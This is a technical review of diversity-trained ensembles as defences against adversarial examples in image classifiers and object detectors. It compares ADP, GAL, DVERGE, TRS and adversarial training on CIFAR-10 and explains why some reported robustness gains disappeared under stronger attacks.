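Smoothness limits how much an attack on one member can harm another. If an attacker moves an image a distance $\epsilon$ along one member's gradient, and another member's gradient is perpendicular to it, the other member's loss can rise by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$, a standard consequence of this definition. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, that is 0.125, so a member that gave the correct label 90% probability would still give it at least 79%. With $\beta = 100$, the limit is 12.5, which allows almost any mistake.

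*TRS* proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that an attack transfers. The lower bound concerns an attack on a model $F$ that aims for one chosen wrong label, with an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$. The probability that it also makes a model $G$ choose that label is at least

$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G + \epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2S}.$$

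Here the attack fails on $F$ with probability at most $\alpha$, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on clean images, and $S$ is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input. $c_F$ and $c_G$ depend on each model's losses, gradient sizes and smoothness. Only $S$ compares the two models, and the bound rises as their gradients become more alike. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't prevent transfer, because attacks transfer more predictably between two smooth models if their gradients are similar.

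The bound is useful for identifying what affects transfer, but not for estimating how often attacks transfer. $c_F$ is defined as the maximum of a quantity over all inputs, and $c_G$ as the minimum of nearly the same quantity. If $F$ and $G$ are the same model, $c_F$ is at least as large as $c_G$, and the bound can't exceed zero as long as $c_G + \epsilon$ is positive, even though every successful attack on a model also works on an exact copy.

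The upper bound matters more to a defender because it implies that smooth models with perpendicular gradients must have low transferability. Training therefore penalises similar gradients and rewards smoothness. The theory assumes both properties hold over the whole input space, but training can only encourage them at the inputs it uses. *TRS* describes the training as efficient, though penalties on input gradients still involve second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

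### What independence would achieve

The case for a vote is strongest if members fail independently. If an attack fools each of five members independently with probability 0.3, the probability that it fools at least three is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163.$$

With 25 members it drops to about 0.017.

Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this for models from a Rashomon set. This is the set of all models for a task that perform almost as well as the best one, typically within 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. For an odd number $k$ of members, each fooled with probability at most $p < 1/2$, the probability that an attack fools a majority is at most

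$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

if the failures are independent. This shrinks exponentially with the size of the ensemble, although it is loose for small ones. For five members and $p = 0.3$ it gives 0.647, about four times the exact figure.

Independence is a strong assumption for networks that learn the same task from the same data. Hsu and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which the correlation between any two members' failures can be as high as $\rho$. The probability of a wrong majority is then at most

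$$\frac{V}{V + (1/2 - p)^2}, \quad \text{where} \quad V = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

$V$ has the same form as the variance of averaged errors in a standard ensemble, so the bound levels off above zero as the ensemble grows.

A simple example shows how much higher the bound can be than the true probability of a wrong majority. Suppose all members succeed or fail together on a share $\rho$ of inputs and fail independently on the rest. Any two members' failures then have a correlation of $\rho$. The table gives the probability of a wrong majority for $p = 0.3$.

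| Correlation | Five members, example | Five members, bound | Unlimited members, example | Unlimited members, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 51.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 17.7% | 59.5% | 3.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.3 | 20.4% | 69.8% | 9.0% | 61.2% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 84.0% | 30.0% | 84.0% |

The bound is loose. For $p = 0.3$, it guarantees that a vote beats a single member only if the correlation is below about 0.08, however many members there are. It is still useful because it shows that correlation limits how much extra members can help. In the example, at a correlation of 0.3, going from five members to an unlimited number still leaves a 9% failure rate.

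Hsu and colleagues mostly study a different use of the Rashomon set, in which an organisation switches to another model after discovering an attack on its current one. They attacked the best decision tree on each of six datasets of personal and financial records, then tested the attacks on the other near-optimal trees. Trees whose predictions on clean data differed more from the attacked tree's tended to withstand the attacks better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the datasets. This supports the idea that diversity reduces transfer, but each attack targeted only one tree rather than several at once.

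### An attacker who aims at every member

Independence applies to a single perturbation that the attacker chooses without regard to the other members, but a white-box attacker can test many perturbations and keep the best. If each candidate fooled each of five members independently with probability 0.3, an attacker who tried 20 independent candidates would have a 97% chance of finding one that fooled a majority.

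An attacker does much better by following gradients than by trying candidates. As in the linear example, a perturbation about 2.2 times as long as one that fools a single member can fool five members with perpendicular gradients, even if attacks on one member never transfer to another. For networks, this assumes that the gradients stay constant along the perturbation. Smoothness makes that assumption more accurate, so the conditions in *TRS* limit transfer from one member but don't rule out a joint attack.

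No arrangement of gradients can fully protect a majority vote. If a direction isn't perpendicular to any of five members' gradients, a small step along it raises some members' losses, and a small step the opposite way raises all the others. One of these groups must contain at least three members, so one of the two steps pushes a majority towards a mistake. Even when the five gradients cancel perfectly, a well-chosen step raises each of three members' losses by about 41% as much as a step of the same size aimed at that member alone. A detector that requires unanimity can avoid this problem in principle, because it needs only one member to resist.

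The theorems of Hsu and colleagues still hold under a joint attack, because they allow any rule for choosing the perturbation. But $p$ and $\rho$ depend on the attack as well as on the members, so values measured under one attack are a poor guide to those under another. If the joint attack fools each member more than half the time, the theorems no longer apply, and voting can be wrong more often than a single member. With $p = 0.6$ and independent failures, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

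In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, at most 6% of attacks transferred from one member to another. If the other two members failed independently, an attack on one member would produce a wrong majority no more than about 12% of the time. A direct attack on the whole ensemble, with the same limit of 0.03 per pixel, reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. Some of the difference may be because the ensemble averages probabilities instead of voting, but low transfer between members didn't make them fail independently under a joint attack.

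Hsu and colleagues argue that joint attacks are difficult in practice, because attacking several diverse models at once takes a lot of computation and a perturbation that fools all of them may not exist. They report that switching models remained feasible under such attacks on decision trees. The computation argument is reasonable for trees, which have no gradients to follow. But for neural networks, each step requires about one gradient calculation per member, and any standard white-box attack on the ensemble's averaged output is already a joint attack.

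A black-box attacker can't calculate those gradients, which is why Kariyappa and Qureshi limit their claims to black-box attacks and Yang and colleagues focus on them. But such an attacker can train a substitute ensemble and make perturbations on that instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest that these perturbations might transfer better if the substitute ensemble is diverse, and Hsu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues which found that diversity among substitute models strengthens transfer attacks.

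Lowering $p$ under a direct attack requires individually robust members, as Bui and colleagues concluded. Yang and colleagues therefore combine DVERGE with adversarial training by adding a loss on attacks against the member itself. The two goals compete for the networks' limited capacity, because adversarial training removes fragile patterns while DVERGE spreads them among the members. DVERGE's loss is also a sum over all the other members, so adding members shifts the balance towards DVERGE unless its weight is reduced.

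## How diverse ensembles compare with standard ensembles

A defender needs to know whether a diverse ensemble as a whole is more robust than a standard one, not only whether attacks transfer less between its members. In a fair comparison, both ensembles have the same number of members, a similar training budget and similar accuracy on clean images. Both also face attacks that have the same limit on perturbation size, target the whole ensemble and take account of how it works. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

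Yang and colleagues could have trained about 30 standard members in the time they took to train three with DVERGE, but the extra members would probably have added little robustness. Going from three standard members to eight raised robust accuracy under a direct attack only from 1.1% to 2.8%. Adversarial training, which takes about as long as DVERGE, is a stronger baseline than a larger standard ensemble.

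An ensemble's measured accuracy also depends on how much the attacker may change each pixel. Pang and colleagues mostly tested ADP on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 0.01 or 0.02 per pixel, while Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL at 0.03 and 0.09. A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale, and 0.03 is about 8. An ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept 56.5% accuracy under a direct attack at 0.01 but only 10.7% at 0.03.

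Robustness can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of three adversarially trained models labelled 77.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ensemble of three standard models. If attacks are rare, the added robustness may not justify losing about 17 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

### The measured gains

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at two perturbation limits. Figures in brackets are for a standard ensemble of the same size in the same test. Training times are multiples of the standard ensemble's. The black-box attacks use perturbations made on a substitute ensemble. One row comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tested several published defences with stronger attacks. A dash marks a missing figure.

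| Training method | Source | Members | Training time | Clean accuracy | White-box, 0.01 | Black-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Pang and colleagues | 3 | 1.1 | 93.4% (93.2%) | 48.4% (23.4%) | – |
| ADP | Yang and colleagues | 3 | 2.0 | 92.8% (93.9%) | 9.3% (1.1%) | 0% (0%) |
| ADP | *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 3 | – | – | 0% | – |
| GAL | Kariyappa and Qureshi | 5 | – | 84.0% (88.9%) | – | 50.0% (8.6%) |
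| GAL | Yang and colleagues | 3 | 7.5 | 88.3% (93.9%) | 9.3% (1.1%) | 39.8% (0%) |
| DVERGE | Yang and colleagues | 3 | 10.5 | 91.3% (93.9%) | 37.4% (1.1%) | 51.0% (0%) |
| DVERGE | Yang and colleagues | 8 | – | 91.1% (94.4%) | 56.5% (2.8%) | 65.0% (0%) |
| TRS | *TRS* | – | – | – | 50.5% | – |
| Adversarial training | Yang and colleagues | 3 | 11.5 | 77.2% (93.9%) | 69.1% (1.1%) | 73.2% (0%) |
| Adversarial training | Yang and colleagues | 8 | – | 79.4% (94.4%) | 70.9% (2.8%) | 74.9% (0%) |
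| DVERGE with adversarial training | Yang and colleagues | 8 | – | 85.0% (94.4%) | 72.3% (2.8%) | 76.8% (0%) |

ADP, GAL and DVERGE all did much better than standard ensembles in their designers' own tests. The three white-box figures for ADP range from 48.4% to 0% at the same limit, which shows how much such results depend on the attack.

### Why ADP's first results were too high

Pang and colleagues attacked their ensembles directly with several methods. Against projected gradient descent, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation size of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. The gain against the Carlini-Wagner attack was smaller, from 45.2% to 54.9% at a middle setting. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under projected gradient descent at 0.01 rose only from 11.7% to 18.3%. They suggest that with so many classes, each wrong label gets too little probability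 for the training to adjust it easily.

Oddly, when Pang and colleagues went from three members to five, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 23.4% to 37.4% for the standard ensemble but fell from 48.4% to 44.2% for ADP, so ADP's advantage shrank from 25 points to about 7. Under Yang and colleagues' stronger attack, standard ensembles of three and five members were only 1.1% and 1.8% accurate. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Pang and colleagues probably measured most of the standard ensembles' robustness only because their attack was weak.

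*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives other warning signs, including that ADP appeared more robust than adversarial training. Under the basic iterative method at 0.02, for example, ADP kept 31.0% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained ensemble. A real advantage over adversarial training would be surprising, because ADP trains only on clean images.

The main fault was that the attacks stopped too early. Projected gradient descent and two similar attacks took only ten steps each, so they were unlikely to find the strongest perturbations. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 1,000 steps, which is still rather few because it also has to tune one of its own settings. The re-evaluation used the networks that Pang and colleagues had released, with perturbations limited to 0.01. Larger steps alone reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and many more steps reduced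 it to 10%. Repeating the attack from several random starting points reduced it to 7%. The researchers then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

None of these changes exploited the diversity term. An attacker with access to the networks could have made them without knowing how ADP works, so breaking the defence did not require an attack designed for it.

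Pang and colleagues tried many attacks, but three of them were close variants of one method. If one of the three fails to find an adversarial example, the others probably will too, so a long list of attacks can be a weaker test than two that search in different ways.

Yang and colleagues found another reason to suspect gradient masking in their own ADP ensembles. With eight members and a perturbation limit of 0.02, accuracy was 4.9% under the direct attack but only 0.4% under attacks made on a substitute model.

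### Other ensembles that failed under stronger attacks

The same re-evaluation covered two more ensemble defences. One trained each member on a different split of the classes into two groups, then chose the class whose pattern of answers best matched the members' outputs. Its designers hoped that attacks would not transfer between members with different tasks, and reported 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. The attacks in the re-evaluation reduced this to under 5%.

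In the original results, the ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which already suggested that the attack was not working properly. At that limit an attacker can turn every image the same uniform mid-grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can get more than 10% right. The implementation calculated its outputs in a numerically unstable way, which spoiled the gradients that the attack relied on. Removing operations that had no useful effect on the predictions made a strong attack possible.

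The other defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that used low-precision numbers. The original paper reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1. The re-evaluation reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller limit of 0.031 by attacking the average of the three members' probabilities. This attack didn't match the voting rule, because it targeted all three members when fooling two would be enough.

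In 2022, researchers published an attack designed for ensembles. It reduced the robust accuracy of most of the ensemble defences they tested to at or near 0%, using image changes of at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. It worked whether the ensemble averaged probabilities, averaged logits or took a vote, and it could find adversarial examples orders of magnitude faster than other recent white-box attacks.

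Diversity can make ordinary attacks less effective, so ensembles may need to be tested with attacks designed for them. A standard attack on the averaged output follows a combination of the members' gradients. If these gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the attack may progress slowly even though a different step would make most members misclassify the input. If they cancel completely, the attack has no gradient to follow, even though some step still pushes a majority towards a mistake. Diversity training could therefore raise measured robustness by hindering the attack instead of removing adversarial examples.

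### DVERGE and TRS under direct attack

The evidence for DVERGE is stronger than it was for ADP. Yang and colleagues used attacks with 50 steps and five random starts, and in a separate check, increasing the number of steps lowered white-box accuracy by at most 1.2 points. At a perturbation size of 0.01, DVERGE with three members kept 37.4% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for the standard ensemble. Its accuracy rose to 47.7% with five members and 56.5% with eight.

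*TRS* reports nearly the same white-box figures for these methods at 0.01, with 9.0% for ADP, 8.3% for GAL and 37.1% for DVERGE, so a mistake in one experiment is unlikely to have produced the ranking. But both experiments used versions of projected gradient descent, which had levelled off at 7% to 10% on Pang and colleagues' networks before a different kind of attack found the remaining adversarial examples. The DVERGE figures may be too high for the same reason.

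DVERGE's advantage also shrinks quickly as the limit grows. At 0.03, even an ensemble of eight members kept only 10.7% accuracy under direct attack, which is better than the 0% of standard ensembles but still offers little protection.

TRS did somewhat better than DVERGE in its designers' comparison, with 50.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02, against 37.1% and 10.5%. The gap was wider on MNIST, where TRS kept 93.0% at a limit of 0.1 and DVERGE 69.2%. Robustness to small changes spread over many pixels didn't extend to every kind of perturbation. An attack that limits a perturbation's total size instead of the change to each pixel cut accuracy on MNIST to 1.4% for TRS and 0% for DVERGE at its strongest setting.

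### How much of the gain comes from diversity

*TRS* compares its full method with two simpler versions on CIFAR-10. One rewards only different gradients between members, and the other also penalises steep slopes, but only at the training images. The full method rewards both different gradients and smooth members. It searches around each training image for the point where the members' slopes are steepest, and penalises them there.

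| Training rewards | One-step attack, 0.02 | Many-step attack, 0.01 | Many-step attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Different gradients and gentle slopes at training images | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Different gradients and gentle slopes around them (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Different gradients alone gave no protection against the many-step attack, even when its limit was half that of the one-step attack. This supports the theory that smoothness is also needed. Testing with only the one-step attack would have made the worst of the three ensembles look like the best.

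All three versions reward members for having different gradients, so the improvement from 0% to 50.5% came from changing how the training encouraged smoothness. The comparison has no ensemble trained for smoothness alone, so it doesn't show how much the diversity term adds. Searching near each image for the worst slope also resembles adversarial training and may make each member more robust on its own.

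Yang and colleagues' experiments raise a similar doubt about DVERGE, which normally extracts a member's fragile patterns from a randomly chosen layer. When they used only a late layer, attacks transferred less between members than when they used only an early layer, but the ensemble's black-box accuracy at 0.03 was lower (32.8% compared with 50.7%). The early-layer ensemble was more accurate because each member had become better at withstanding attacks on itself.

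The size of the perturbations used in training also affects robustness. An ensemble of three members trained with perturbations of up to 0.03 kept only 4.2% accuracy against black-box attacks of that size, while one trained with perturbations of up to 0.07 kept 53.2%. Larger perturbations may teach each member a more general resistance. Yang and colleagues chose the perturbation size that gave the lowest transfer for each number of members, so their results show the method close to its best.

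Most of ADP's apparent gain came from its entropy term, which alone raised accuracy from 23.4% to 43.2% at a perturbation size of 0.01. The full method reached 48.4%, but only because the attack was weak, so the entropy term's result probably also depended on the weak attack.

### Attacks made on a substitute ensemble

Diversity should help most against attackers who can't see the ensemble's weights and have to rely on transfer. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this by generating adversarial examples against a separately trained ensemble of five standard networks, then feeding them to the target ensemble. They tried five attacks at each perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.03, the most successful attack left the standard residual ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At 0.09, the accuracies were 3.2% and 11.7%.

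They also built an ensemble from four different network designs. Without GAL, its accuracy under the most successful attack at 0.03 was 10.6%, hardly better than the 8.6% for five networks of one design. GAL raised it to 42.4%. Varying the architecture therefore helped much less than training the members to differ.

Ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked images made on a separate, fixed network to the training data, did better than GAL in the same experiments. (Despite its name, the method also works for a single network.) With five residual networks, it kept 65.9% accuracy at 0.03, compared with 50.0% for GAL, and 87.9% on clean images, compared with 84.0%. Adding GAL to it raised accuracy under attack to 71.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.7%. At 0.09, the gain was larger, from 30.5% to 46.3%. Rewarding different gradients therefore helped against these attacks even when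 the members trained on attacked images.

Yang and colleagues used a harder test, in which they made 30 adversarial versions of each test image by attacking standard ensembles of three, five and eight members. They counted a defence as correct on an image only if it labelled all 30 versions correctly. Standard ensembles scored about 10% at a perturbation size of 0.01 and 0% at 0.03. At 0.03, GAL scored 39.8% with three members but only 21.7% with eight, while DVERGE improved from 51.0% with three to 65.0% with eight.

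*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that ADP is a good subject for this kind of test because attacks made on a substitute should fail if ADP reduces transfer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, they mostly succeeded. ADP with three members kept 20.9% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01 and 0% at 0.03. Pang and colleagues had found that attacks transferred less between ADP's own members, but this did not protect the ensemble from attacks made on other networks.

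An attacker who knows which defence is in use can train a substitute ensemble with the same method. When Yang and colleagues did this instead of using a standard substitute, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for DVERGE with three members, from 65.0% to 32.0% for DVERGE with eight, and from 39.8% to 13.8% for GAL with three. These drops don't settle whether diverse substitutes produce more transferable attacks, because the substitutes also resembled their targets more closely. Against ADP, the matching substitute was slightly less effective than a standard one, leaving 1.4% accuracy instead of 0%.

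Even these lower figures come from tests in which the attacker can't query the ensemble. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that an attacker who can submit inputs and see only the final labels may, with enough attempts, do as well as one who follows gradients. It also estimates that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Yang and colleagues' attacks did better than that against standard ensembles, fooling them on every image at 0.03. Still, a robust accuracy of 51% in a transfer test is weak evidence of how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who could query it freely.

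### Ensembles with adversarial training

Adversarially trained ensembles are much more robust to direct attack than any of the ensembles trained only for diversity. In Yang and colleagues' tests at a perturbation size of 0.03, an adversarially trained ensemble of three members kept 48.2% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for DVERGE. Adding members raised accuracy under attack only slightly, to 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. Clean accuracy rose a little more, from 77.2% with three members to 79.4% with eight.

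DVERGE is still more accurate against small transfer attacks. With eight members and a perturbation limit of 0.01, it kept 85.2% accuracy against attacks made on standard ensembles, compared with 78.2% for adversarial training. The two were about level at 0.02, and at 0.03 adversarial training was ahead by 74.9% to 65.0%. DVERGE was also about 12 points more accurate on clean images. It may therefore suit a system whose attackers have no access to it and must keep their changes very faint. But when the attacker trained the substitute model with DVERGE, the defending ensemble's accuracy at 0.01 fell to 77.7%, and Yang and colleagues give no matching figure for adversarial training.

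They also combined the two methods. These are the white-box results for eight members:

| Training method | Clean images | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% | 26.6% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 40.8% | 14.8% |

The combined ensemble was more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images and slightly more accurate at a perturbation limit of 0.01, but less accurate at every larger limit. Its lead at 0.01 reflects its higher clean accuracy, since the attack lowered its accuracy by 12.7 points and the adversarially trained ensemble's by 8.5. Adding DVERGE mainly traded robustness for clean accuracy. A defender might make the same trade by using weaker attacks in adversarial training. Yang and colleagues could shift the balance back towards robustness by halving the weight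 on DVERGE's loss.

However, the two ensembles differ in more than the diversity term. The adversarially trained ensemble trained on attacks against the whole ensemble, while each member of the combined version trained on attacks against itself. Yang and colleagues chose the setup that gave the best results for each method, but some of the difference between the two rows may come from this change in adversarial training rather than from DVERGE.

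When Pang and colleagues also added ADP to adversarial training, accuracy under projected gradient descent at 0.02 rose from 32.8% to 36.2%, but they used the same ten-step attack that had overstated the robustness of ADP alone. Bui and colleagues' gain of 2.4 points with three residual networks is more reliable because they measured it with AutoAttack. In these experiments, once the members were adversarially trained, diversity added at most a few points to robustness under direct attack and sometimes reduced it.

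Single networks have done much better with more data and computation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top entry was a single wide residual network with 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.1% robust accuracy at a limit of 8 brightness levels. The second entry, also a single network, had 70.7% robust accuracy. Both trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. Newer entries may have overtaken them.

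Yang and colleagues' ensemble of eight adversarially trained networks scored 48.9% at almost the same limit, under a weaker attack. This is not a fair test of ensembles, because the eight networks were small and trained on far fewer images. Still, it suggests that a defender with a large budget should first compare the ensemble with one larger network trained on more data. An ensemble of eight also needs eight times as much computation per prediction as one of its members.

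### An ensemble that keeps every detection

The CIFAR-10 experiments combine members by averaging or voting, but other tasks allow different rules. *AdROD* (2026) describes an ensemble defence for the object detectors in self-driving cars. The ensemble keeps an object if any member detects it, so an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to fool every member.

In the tests, attacks succeeded less often as the ensemble grew, but adding members beyond ten brought little benefit. The designers varied both the members' weights and their functions. Either kind of diversity alone gave only weak protection, and the two together gave substantially more. This is some evidence that diversity helps on a task closer to practical use than labelling small photographs. It doesn't show that rewarding disagreement in training would have the same effect, because the members can differ in other ways.

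Keeping every detection also lowers accuracy on clean images, because each added member is another chance to report an object that isn't there. If each of ten members wrongly reports an object in 1% of scenes, independently of the others, the ensemble does so in about 9.6% of them. The measured loss of accuracy was slight but grew with the size of the ensemble. The rule also makes the opposite attack easier, since an attacker who wants the car to detect an object that doesn't exist needs to fool only one member.

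A second version of *AdROD* saves computation by running the ensemble only when the base detector loses an object. At some settings it saves little, because ordinary detectors often miss an object briefly and each miss triggers the ensemble.
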